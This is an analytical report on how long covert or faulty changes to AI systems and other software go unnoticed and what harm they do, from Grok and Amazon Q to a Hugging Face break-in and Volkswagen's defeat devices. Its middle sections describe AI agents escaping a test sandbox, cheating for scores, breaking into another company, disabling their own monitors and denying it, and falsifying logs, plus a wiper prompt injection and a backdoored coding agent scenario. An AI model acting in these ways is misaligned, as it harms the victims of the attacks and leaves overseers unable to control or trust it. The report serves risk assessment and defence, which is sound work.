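A habit that a model learns in training can last longer still. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent. The increase did not seem alarming, and the company found the cause only after it launched GPT-5.4, around March 2026.

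Most of the goblin mentions came from one optional personality, called Nerdy. It produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as everything else. A reward designed to encourage its playful style had favoured answers that mentioned creatures. The habit then spread to conversations that did not use Nerdy. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training data may have reinforced it.

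OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and the habit appeared in that model too. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the habit. The goblin habit was harmless, which probably explains the lack of urgency. Still, the case is evidence against relying on later training to remove an unwanted behaviour, since it became more common from one model to the next.

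### A hidden change that its maker disclosed

The closest match to a covert, selective change is one that Anthropic made on purpose. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it had set the model to give weaker answers to requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. The change was not meant to reverse the answers. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping people who break its ban on using Claude to build competing models.

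The public learned of the policy within hours because Anthropic had disclosed it. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the disclosure is on page 13 of the model's system card, a 319-page document about its safety. Researchers were furious, and some called the policy secret sabotage. The next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that users would see whenever a request went to a less capable model.

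In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it hid the restriction because a visible safeguard, which people can probe for weaknesses, takes time to make robust. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and be ready sooner. These advantages would presumably appeal to a saboteur too.

Without the disclosure, outsiders might have taken a long time to find this change. It affected 0.03 per cent of traffic, so a tester would need to check about 10,000 random answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an affected one, and would then have to distinguish deliberate weakness from an ordinary poor answer. Specialists who used the model for AI development would have seen affected answers much sooner, but might have assumed the model was just bad at the task.

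### Did companies catch the obvious changes faster?

The table shows how long the company took to notice each problem, where its account allows an estimate, and the time from the start of each change to its removal.

| Case | Cause | Part changed | Users or answers affected | Time to notice | Time to fix | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Unauthorised edit | System prompt | Answers about who spreads misinformation | Unknown | Unknown | Biased answers about Musk and Trump |
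| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorised edit | System prompt | Many replies on X | Hours | Several hours | Misleading political replies |
| Grok, July 2025 | Company update | Instructions to the model | Many replies on X | By the next morning | 16 hours | Hate speech, a misidentified woman |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Company update | Weights | Most ChatGPT users | About 2 days after full release | About 4 days | Flattery, support for delusions |
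| Claude routing, August 2025 | Fault | Servers | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | About 3 weeks | 30 days | Poorer answers |
| Claude stray characters, August 2025 | Fault | Servers | A small share of users | Up to 8 days | 8 days | Garbled answers |
| Claude compiler, August 2025 | Fault | Servers | Some answers from two or three models | Up to 10 days | 10 to 18 days | Poorer answers |
| Claude Code reasoning, March 2026 | Company decision | Settings | Users who kept the default | Soon after release | 34 days | Poorer code |
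| Claude Code lost reasoning, March 2026 | Fault | The tool's software | Sessions resumed after an hour | Over a week to find the cause | 15 days | Forgetful, repetitive work |
| Claude Code short answers, April 2026 | Company decision | System prompt | Claude Code users | Up to 4 days | 4 days | 3% lower score on one test |
| ChatGPT goblins, from November 2025 | Badly designed reward | Weights | "Goblin" up by 175% | Same month, but about 4 months to find the cause | Still present in GPT-5.5 | None |
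| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Company policy | Safeguards | About 0.03% of traffic | Known from the start | New policy announced after 1 day | Weakened answers |

The cases broadly fit the idea that companies catch conspicuous changes in hours and subtle ones in days or weeks. Grok's absurd or hateful replies in May and July stopped within a day, while GPT-4o's flattery lasted several days and the Claude routing fault lasted a month. But this test is partly circular, because people are more likely to call a change conspicuous if somebody noticed it quickly.

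In the earlier formula, detection depends on both p, the share of answers that change, and r, the chance that a reader recognises a changed answer. Grok's May edit had a high p and a high r, while the GPT-4o incident had a high p but a lower r. The stray Thai characters had a high r, because a single English answer containing them would have revealed the problem, but a low p. That fault lasted eight days, probably because few users encountered it. Disguised harm on a single subject would have a low p and a low r.

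Other differences between the cases may also explain the timing. Anyone on X could read and compare Grok's replies, whereas most conversations with ChatGPT and Claude are private. A company also has to think a problem is worth investigating. Users complained about Claude for weeks before Anthropic investigated, and OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o before its release, but neither company treated these warnings as proof that something was wrong.

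People noticed most of these problems because they found the answers offensive, irritating or useless. A man who receives friendly advice to take ibuprofen with warfarin has no reason to complain until he bleeds, and even then he may not blame the chatbot. A disguised change could therefore last longer than the Claude faults did. But a company would probably treat a report of dangerous medical advice far more urgently than a report about goblins, and a doctor who saw two such patients might report the problem.

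The incidents provide much less evidence about harm than about timing, because no company's account includes the number of people who suffered. OpenAI acknowledged that its flattering model raised concerns about mental health, but gave no figures. Even a legitimate update can distress people. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when a companion's personality changed.

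Twelve cases from three companies are too few to estimate a typical detection time, and most of the details come from the companies themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI admit embarrassing mistakes, which makes their accounts more believable, but outsiders cannot check their internal records. xAI has revealed much less about the two unauthorised edits, which are the cases that most resemble sabotage.

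The record may also be missing the longest and shortest incidents. It can't include covert changes that nobody found, and companies have little reason to write about a bad change that they caught within minutes.

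## Incidents involving AI agents that act on computers

An agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only when somebody follows it. If a company lets an agent manage its customer records and someone reverses the agent so that it deletes them, the records are lost as soon as the command runs.

A provider can also run thousands of copies of one model at once, and a change to the model would affect every copy. Some of the copies' actions would be permanent. A company with a backup can restore deleted files, but it can't take back data that a criminal has copied, and it may not recover money that an agent has paid into the wrong account.

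An obvious change in an AI system's behavior is much more dangerous when the system can act on computers. Grok's most absurd replies stopped within a day, and readers could ignore them in the meantime. An agent that deleted files would be just as easy to notice, but only after some users had lost their work.

### Tampering with Amazon's coding assistant

In July 2025 an intruder tampered with Amazon Q, an AI agent that helps developers write software, and Amazon then delivered the altered version to its customers. The intruder changed the extension that connects the agent to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) describes an added instruction to return the computer to a "near-factory state" and delete the user's files and cloud resources. If the agent had followed the instruction, this would have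 been an open reversal, since a tool for building software would have destroyed software. As with Grok, the intruder changed the instructions, not the model.

The change went unnoticed in Amazon's public code for four days. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public records to date the insertion to 13 July and the tampered release to 17 July. Amazon released a clean version about 31 hours after the tampered one. Developers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times over its whole history, so that figure is only an upper limit on how many people received the tampered version.

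The instruction did no known damage because it never ran. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, attributes this to a syntax error in the intruder's code. The intruder told reporters that the defect was deliberate. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the intruder wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and said they could have done much more damage. Under either explanation, Amazon's safeguards did not prevent the damage.

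Amazon found the tampering while investigating a weakness in its service that builds software from code. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had reported the weakness, as AWS (2025) explains in a separate bulletin, and somebody had already used it to alter the extension. In an earlier version of its statement, quoted in AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), Amazon said it found the altered code through "deeper forensic analysis".

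If the instruction had worked, users who lost their files would probably have reported the problem in much less than 31 hours. Their reports would have protected people who had not yet updated, but would not have restored anyone's files. The wider harm would have depended on what the developers were working on. For example, deleting the cloud systems that a hospital uses to manage appointments could affect thousands of patients.

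### The break-in at Hugging Face

A July 2026 attack better shows what working agents can do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody ordered the attack, so it was not a reversal, and it is relevant here only as evidence of how far a large group of agents can get before people stop them.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test with reduced safeguards and tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both barriers. The test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved, and agents stuck on those 198 began looking for ways to cheat.

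Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored.

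The attack grew quickly because the agents shared what they found. Early on 11 July, one agent discovered a way to extract information from Hugging Face's servers. After another agent reproduced it, hundreds switched from other projects to the attack, whereas a human gang would have had to recruit and train that many people. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board in this period quickly took part.

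The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, according to its account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That is an average of about 160 an hour. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test.

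Hugging Face's customers could have fared much worse. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents obtained permission to change some of the company's code, but that Hugging Face found no alterations in the software it had released. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) likewise reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models. Agents with a destructive aim might have tried to alter or delete some of this code or these models. Deleting data often takes less time than finding and copying the right file.

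Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, about two and a half days after they entered its systems. It used AI to detect the intrusion and reconstruct it from the records. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a criminal, so the company used a model it could run itself. If a model's outputs were reversed, the victims would have even more reason to keep a model independent of it available.

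OpenAI took longer to realise what had happened. On 27 June, before the break-in, a monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to agents in the same kind of test but advised that the test could continue. The agents then overloaded an internal service, which OpenAI repaired before restarting the tests on 7 July. Its monitoring did not produce another alert until 19 July, and by then agents had also gained control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

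These agents are not very representative of the ones customers use. Most ran on an unreleased model, their task was hacking, and OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged their behaviour as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and did not check the company's report. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records examined, so even a company with complete logs may have trouble reconstructing what its agents did.

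OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents switched off security alerts on 3 October 2026, and that another removed its own monitor three days later and denied doing so (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). The company did not have a satisfying explanation.

Outsiders may also find agents' activity before their developer reports it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

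### A hypothetical coding agent that plants flaws

An agent can also do harm slowly, through work that people accept and use. Banerjee and Aarne open their study with an invented scenario set in late 2028. Chinese intelligence officers corrupt the training data of a leading coding agent, which then adds subtle security flaws only to American software projects. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies use the software, and the officers exploit the flaws to enter payment systems, military systems and critical infrastructure. When the AI company discovers the corruption nine months later, nobody can distinguish safe code from corrupted code, so government and industry have to rewrite years of work.

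This would be a covert, selective reversal, and it would not require a secret loyalty.

Banerjee and Aarne assume that by then AI writes about 95 per cent of new code at top American technology companies. They also give a figure of 25 to 30 per cent for major technology companies, based on older remarks by the heads of Microsoft and Google. In a 2025 survey reported by SC Media, 42 per cent of developers who used AI said it had written at least half of their code. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025, but he is not a typical programmer.

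As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The 95 per cent premise is therefore plausible for those companies, perhaps well before 2028. This is weaker evidence about hospitals and power companies, where a flaw could do more harm.

The scenario also requires one agent to write a large part of that code. If companies divided their work equally among five agents, corrupting one would affect about a fifth of the work, which could still include many important systems. The flaw would also probably have to persist through at least one update over nine months, as ChatGPT's goblin habit did.

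Code review and testing would catch some of the flaws. Ordinary tests run a program and check the results, so they are good at finding code that doesn't work. They are worse at finding a login-check mistake that matters only in rare circumstances, because the program works normally until somebody attacks it. Automatic scanners can find familiar kinds of dangerous code, and a human reviewer or another company's AI model may find some of the rest. But the Claude Code fault of March 2026 got through several reviews, even though nobody was trying to hide it.

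Suppose the agent makes a million changes to American software and plants a flaw in one out of every 10,000. If review and testing catch 90 of the resulting 100 flaws, ten remain, and one may be enough to break into a particular bank. However, if companies compared the 90 flaws that were caught, they might notice that the same agent kept making similar mistakes. They can also check the agent's earlier changes, because companies keep their code and usually record each change to it.

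The scenario is weakest on the number of flaws. Banerjee and Aarne write that the agent keeps its flaws within the normal range for AI-written software, but also that the officers exploit a surge in flaws. The companies would be more likely to notice a larger surge. The officers' real advantage would be knowing what kind of flaw to look for, which could help them find a few planted ones among thousands of ordinary mistakes. Once the companies worked out the pattern, they could search for it too and might not have to rewrite everything.

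Repairs would still be slow. Rolling back a chatbot stops the bad advice, but after rolling back a coding agent, people would still have to fix the code it had already written. However, a security flaw usually does little damage until someone exploits it, so defenders would have time to act that they would not have after a mass deletion.

An attacker can also make a coding assistant plant flaws in code without altering the model. SC Media reported a demonstration by the company Pillar Security in which a malicious file led two popular assistants to add harmful code to a project. This method affects only projects that contain the file, so it would be much harder to reach a whole economy this way than by altering the model.

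### Agents in government and military use

Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 per cent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, has reached more than 1.3 million users. Staff can use the platform to create agents that work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data, and AI models also run on the military's classified networks. The paper also cites press reports of systems with embedded AI helping to identify and prioritise targets in live operations.

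These figures measure how many people use AI, but the danger depends more on what agents are allowed to do without a person's approval. A reversed model that summarised intelligence could mislead analysts, but somebody would still have to act on the summary. One that helped choose targets could contribute to deaths more directly, especially if officers approved its choices quickly. In a war, such a model could cause several hundred deaths with far fewer users than a chatbot would need.

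Classified networks offer some protection because they are separate from the public internet. If someone altered a provider's public service, the change should not reach a copy on a classified network until somebody installed the new version there. That delay would not help if the new version had been trained on corrupted data and nobody had noticed.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that governments should treat AI models as possible insider threats. Most existing rules on such threats refer to people, so they may not cover a model with the same access. The researchers recommend testing models in the settings where staff will use them, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the harm if testing and monitoring fail. They worry about models that misbehave without anyone intending it, but the same measures would help against a model that someone had altered.

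In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.

### Permissions, backups and human approval

The simplest way to limit damage is to give an agent few permissions. A coding agent that can edit only one project can ruin that project but should not be able to access the company's payroll. This approach has limits, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident had no permission to be in the company's systems at all. Dubach notes that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys, but that the agents still opened one item containing 136 keys. Keys that expire quickly and each open only one system would be less useful to an intruder.

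Backups limit the damage from deletion, as long as the agent can't delete them too. The instruction added to Amazon Q targeted cloud storage as well as the user's computer, so a developer who kept a backup in the same cloud account might have lost both copies. Backups also don't prevent harm from stolen data, and restoring a large service can take long enough to cause harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted services around the world without destroying their data.

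Requiring human approval means that a person again reads the system's output before it takes effect, but this is slow. Checking each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack for ten seconds would have taken about 49 hours. Companies therefore have an incentive to require approval only for actions they consider risky, and they can misjudge the risk. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that two of its coding tools could run certain commands without confirmation, so instructions hidden in a malicious file could trigger them.

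Approval also works only if the person giving it recognises a bad action. In August 2026 CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reported that AI models had created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. Approval offers little protection against an insider who can alter both the agent and the software that requests approval.

A provider that runs every copy of an agent can stop them all. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its existing tests had not captured, then restored limited access with more monitoring and more control for users. Stopping software on customers' own computers is harder. After someone tampered with Amazon Q, AWS could withdraw the bad version, but it had to ask people who had already installed it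 to remove it.

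## Cases of altered or faulty software outside AI

Ordinary software has a longer record of failures than AI, with better evidence about harm. In a few cases, including one involving medical advice, prosecutors, regulators and researchers have determined how long a trusted system worked against its users and how it affected them.

### An opioid alert in doctors' software

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records. It earned money by selling drug companies alerts, which are messages that appear while a doctor is seeing a patient and suggest a test or treatment. In March 2016 an opioid maker signed a contract to pay nearly $1 million, mainly for an alert about pain. Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020) notes that Reuters identified the drug company as Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin.

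The criminal charge, *United States of America v. Practice Fusion, Inc* (US Department of Justice, 2020), describes what Purdue was buying. Purdue's main products were extended-release opioids, which act for many hours and carry a greater risk of overdose. The leading one was labeled only for severe, round-the-clock pain that other treatments could not control. Doctors had become more cautious and were prescribing lower doses.

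Purdue and Practice Fusion first discussed an alert that would help doctors screen patients for risk of opioid abuse. Purdue was not interested, according to the prosecutor's account in VTDigger, a Vermont news site. Practice Fusion instead offered an alert aimed partly at patients who had never taken opioids. Its staff estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the estimate out of the written proposal and explain it in person.

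The alert went live in July 2016. It prompted the doctor to record a pain score, then suggested a longer questionnaire for patients with repeated high scores or chronic pain, and then recommended a treatment plan, which the doctor could choose from an alphabetical menu of ten options. "Opioid Therapy" appeared between physical therapy and "Pain resolved", whether or not the patient met the conditions on the drug's label.

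The alert was very well disguised. It drew attention to pain and presented a dangerous drug as one ordinary choice among several. Crowell & Moring's *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government’s Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification*, a law firm's commentary, points out that the alert's menu also offered education, biofeedback and non-opioid painkillers, and that the government discounted research the companies had cited. A doctor reading the menu would have found no false statement in it.

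By the end of November the alert had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients. In December Practice Fusion presented its results at Purdue's headquarters. Prescriptions were shifting towards extended-release opioids, yet only 39 per cent of patients treated with them had less pain, the lowest share for any treatment compared. A Purdue lawyer had reservations and considered pausing the program. The documents Practice Fusion then sent for legal review did not mention the commercial aim, and the alert stayed in place for over two more years.

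Practice Fusion removed the alert in about April 2019, after it had appeared more than 230 million times. A government investigation made the scheme public the following January, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). Tens of thousands of doctors' offices had used the software. The doctors' training did not reliably protect them, perhaps because doctors are also prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking.

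Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks and agreed to pay $145 million. According to the department's announcement, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, this included just over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and about $118.6 million in civil settlements. The civil settlements also covered claims, which the company did not admit, that it had obtained official certification dishonestly and made similar deals for thirteen other alerts. The company also had to let an independent organisation review every future sponsored alert. Covington, another law firm, describes the case as the department's first criminal action against a maker of health-records software.

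### What the alert did to prescribing

The Department of Justice concluded that the alert led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions for extended-release opioids, or fewer than one for every 2,000 alerts. The alert almost never changed the choice of drug, but it appeared often enough to have a large total effect.

Li and Zhou (2025) measured the effect independently in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*. They compared 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the scheme with other doctors in the same areas and specialties. Their data covered prescriptions from 2013 to 2021 under Medicare, the US government's insurance programme mainly for older people.

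In 2016–18, doctors using Practice Fusion's software made 5.9 per cent more claims for long-acting opioids than would otherwise have been expected. The difference was 11.6 per cent in 2019–21, almost all of which came after the alert was removed. These effects were small in absolute terms, about 0.7 extra claims per doctor per year in the first period and 1.4 in the second. Prescriptions for short-acting opioids, which Purdue was not trying to sell through the alert, did not rise.

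Long-acting opioid claims fell in both groups as regulators and doctors became more careful. Practice Fusion's doctors averaged 16.2 claims a year before the scheme and 9.5 at the end, while the comparison group went from 17.5 to 8.7. The alert slowed the decline, which is much harder to spot in the totals than a sudden increase.

Li and Zhou think the lasting effect is more likely to have come from a change in the doctors' habits than from addicted patients who kept returning for more. The number of patients receiving the drugs rose, but the amount per patient did not, and the effect was about as large among doctors who had moved to another city and so had mostly new patients. The effect was smaller in states where the 2020 settlement attracted more public attention.

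These findings depend on the assumption that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the alert. The results stay statistically significant at the 5 per cent level if that assumption is moderately wrong, but not if the groups drifted apart after 2016 as fast as they ever had before. The persistence still matters for a reversed chatbot, because a rollback stops new bad answers, but someone who has been told by a chatbot that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin may go on believing it. The provider would also have to tell people what had been wrong.

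Nobody has established how many people died because of the alert. The closest measure of injury comes from Li and Zhou, who found that areas with 1 per cent more Practice Fusion doctors had 0.48 per cent more Medicare patients who needed treatment for opioid abuse in 2020–21. This correlation between areas cannot be used to calculate the number of deaths.

Practice Fusion built a new alert to sell a drug rather than reversing a sound one, so this case is also not strictly a reversal. But it shows that a company can put slanted medical advice in front of tens of thousands of professionals for almost three years.

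### Volkswagen's defeat devices

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. During the test, the car limited its output of nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to harmful fine particles in the air, but on the road it emitted far more. Engineers call such software a defeat device. It resembles a backdoor in an AI model, except that the trigger, the emissions test, produced the good behaviour rather than the bad.

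*Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles* (Chossière, Malina and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 11 million cars sold between 2008 and 2015 had the software. On European roads, these cars emitted an average of 0.85 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, compared with a legal limit of 0.18.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring emissions from a Jetta and a Passat in ordinary driving, and published the results in 2014 (Barrett, Speth and colleagues, 2015, *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*). As with a backdoor, finding it required different test conditions, not more tests of the same kind. Results from two cars were enough to raise concern about hundreds of thousands, because the others ran the same kind of software.

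Volkswagen carried out a voluntary recall in December 2014, which failed to solve the problem. It admitted the cheating only after American regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models, and the regulators made the matter public in September 2015. A provider that had altered its own chatbot could likewise respond to complaints with a fix that did little. In Volkswagen's case, the regulators could withhold approval, which the company needed, until they got an explanation.

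Chossière and colleagues estimated the deaths caused by the roughly 2.6 million of these cars sold in Germany. They calculated the extra emissions, modelled how the pollution spread through the atmosphere, and applied earlier research on how pollution affects death rates. Their central estimate for emissions up to 2015 is 1,200 early deaths across Europe, with a 95 per cent range of 130 to 2,800. The range is wide partly because the emissions figure is based on 21 road measurements.

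Other estimates differ, as expected from models with so many steps. An earlier study that Chossière and colleagues discuss estimated 5,000 deaths from affected cars across Europe, using a simpler method that assumes twice as many deaths per tonne of pollution. In the United States, where Volkswagen had sold 482,000 of the cars, Barrett and colleagues estimated 59 early deaths, with a range of 10 to 150. *Public health impact and economic costs of Volkswagen’s lack of compliance* (2016) estimates 5 to 50 American deaths from a single year of driving.

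The economists Alexander and Schwandt (2022) compared places in the United States that received more of the cars with places that received fewer, a method that does not rely on a model of the atmosphere. A summary of their research, *The impact of car pollution on infant and child health*, reports that where the cheating raised car exhaust by 10 per cent, the rate of low birth weight rose by 1.9 per cent and the rate of acute asthma attacks among children by 8 per cent.

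The central estimate for the German part of the scandal is 1,200 deaths, which alone would count as mass harm by the threshold of hundreds of deaths. Yet nobody could have found it by counting deaths. Over eight years, it amounts to 150 deaths a year, an increase of about 0.04 per cent on the more than 400,000 that outdoor air pollution from all sources causes in Europe annually. Bleeds among people on warfarin would be hard to detect for the same reason, so testing the system itself matters much more than watching for victims.

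Correcting the cars was slow because owners had to bring them to a garage. Chossière and colleagues expected that, without a recall, the German cars would cause another 2,900 early deaths over their remaining years on the road. A recall finished by the end of 2016 would prevent 2,700 of these, and one finished a year later 2,600. The provider of a chatbot can replace the model on its own servers in about a day, so a much smaller share of the harm should come after the fault is discovered.

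### A faulty heart-risk calculator

Medical software can give wrong advice for years by accident. QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. British general practitioners used it to decide whom to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. In May 2016 Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, warned that the version built into SystmOne, a records system, had been giving some patients the wrong score. The fault dated from 2009, and roughly 2,500 practices used SystmOne.

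Some patients may have taken statins unnecessarily, and others may have gone without statins that would have helped them. The regulator judged the risk to patients to be low and asked doctors to reassess those affected. Its warning did not include a count of heart attacks or strokes, so the harm is unmeasured.

A hypothetical example illustrates why the harm from such a fault would be hard to measure. Suppose the fault denied statins to 10,000 people whose true risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years was 10 per cent. About 1,000 of them would have one. If statins cut the risk by a quarter, they would have prevented about 250 of these. Spread across 2,500 practices, the 250 would amount to one extra heart attack or stroke for every ten practices in a decade, too few for any doctor to notice.

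The calculator produced a believable number, so a doctor would need a second, correct calculator to know that it was wrong. A chatbot that swaps two drug names is a very similar case. A harmful change can therefore last for years even if nobody is hiding it.

### Sudden failures at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

CrowdStrike's security software runs on other organisations' computers. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to it crashed those running Windows. CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

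CrowdStrike tested its main software extensively and released it in stages. The faulty file was of a different type, made for responding quickly to new threats, and went to customers without a staged release. An automatic checker should have rejected the file but had a bug. Staff trusted the checker partly because several earlier updates of the same type had worked. The company has since promised staged releases for these files too. The weak point was the fast route for urgent changes, which could also be a weak point for a chatbot's system prompt.

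Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, 2024). This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but those affected included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed, so staff had to restart many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) records that about 99 per cent of the company's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

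Delta Air Lines told investors that the disruption made it cancel about 7,000 flights in five days, lose $380 million in revenue and spend another $170 million. The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion across the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

Harm to patients is much less clear. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to find disrupted services at 759 American hospitals. Of the 1,098 disrupted services, 239 dealt directly with patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The researchers measured which services went down, not whether anyone's treatment suffered. Some patients may well have been harmed, but these figures don't show how many.

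On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital put new trading software into use but failed to install it on one of its eight servers, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm. That server ran an old function that Knight no longer used, and it sent millions of orders to the market in response to 212 ordinary customer orders. Within 45 minutes Knight had traded more than 397 million shares, and it eventually lost over $460 million.

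Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them because the firm did not treat such messages as alerts. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This made those servers run the old function too, and the losses grew. Rolling back software only helps if the earlier version is sound and the people doing it have understood the fault.

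### Did the covert changes do more harm?

| Case | Deliberate | What users could see | Time in place | Reach | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion | Yes, for profit | A normal medical alert | About 2 years 9 months | Over 230 million alerts | Tens of thousands of extra opioid prescriptions, deaths unknown |
| Volkswagen | Yes, for profit | Nothing unusual | About 7 years | 11 million cars | Estimated 1,200 early deaths from cars in Germany and 59 from cars in the US |
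| QRISK2 in SystmOne | No | A believable risk score | About 7 years | Roughly 2,500 practices | Not measured |
| CrowdStrike | No | Crashed computers | 78 minutes, then days of repairs | 8.5 million devices | Billions of dollars, harm to patients unknown |
| Knight Capital | No | A flood of orders | 45 minutes | One firm's trading | Over $460 million |

The covert changes lasted thousands of times longer than the sudden failures and appear to have done more damage to health, although that conclusion rests almost entirely on the Volkswagen case. A short failure can still be extremely expensive if enough organisations depend on the same product. Chossière and colleagues valued the years of life lost because of the German cars at €1.9 billion, which is less than Parametrix's estimate of what CrowdStrike's update cost large American companies.

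In all three long cases, the people using the system had no easy way to see that it was wrong. Profit does not explain why the covert changes lasted, since nobody profited from the faulty heart-risk calculator and it lasted about as long as Volkswagen's software. The pattern is weaker in chatbots, where absurd replies stopped within hours and subtler faults lasted for weeks.

The profit motive also gave people a reason to hide the change when questions came up, as Practice Fusion did when it prepared documents for the lawyers. It probably limited the damage too, because Volkswagen wanted to sell cars and Practice Fusion wanted to sell an alert, and neither would have gained from conspicuous deaths. A saboteur who wanted to hurt people would not have that reason for restraint. The saboteur's change might do more harm each day and therefore attract attention sooner.

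These five well-known cases are a poor sample, and the way they became well known could explain much of the contrast between sudden failures and covert schemes. Companies withdraw faulty updates all the time, and most of these never make the news. CrowdStrike and Knight are famous because their failures were exceptionally costly, so the typical sudden failure is far milder. The record of covert schemes includes only those that somebody discovered. Some undiscovered schemes may have lasted even longer, and others may have been too small to interest a prosecutor. Practice Fusion's opioid alert was the subject of a criminal case and a detailed study of its effects, but a fair sample would also include the company's thirteen other sponsored deals.

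Part of the apparent difference in deaths may also come from what researchers were able to count. They could estimate Volkswagen's death toll using decades of research on air pollution, but nobody has a comparable formula for the effect of a hospital computer being down for a morning.

The best-supported finding is that believable errors can last for years in systems that experts use every day. The claim that covert changes usually do more total harm than obvious ones is plausible for health, but these cases cannot establish it.

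### How an AI system would differ

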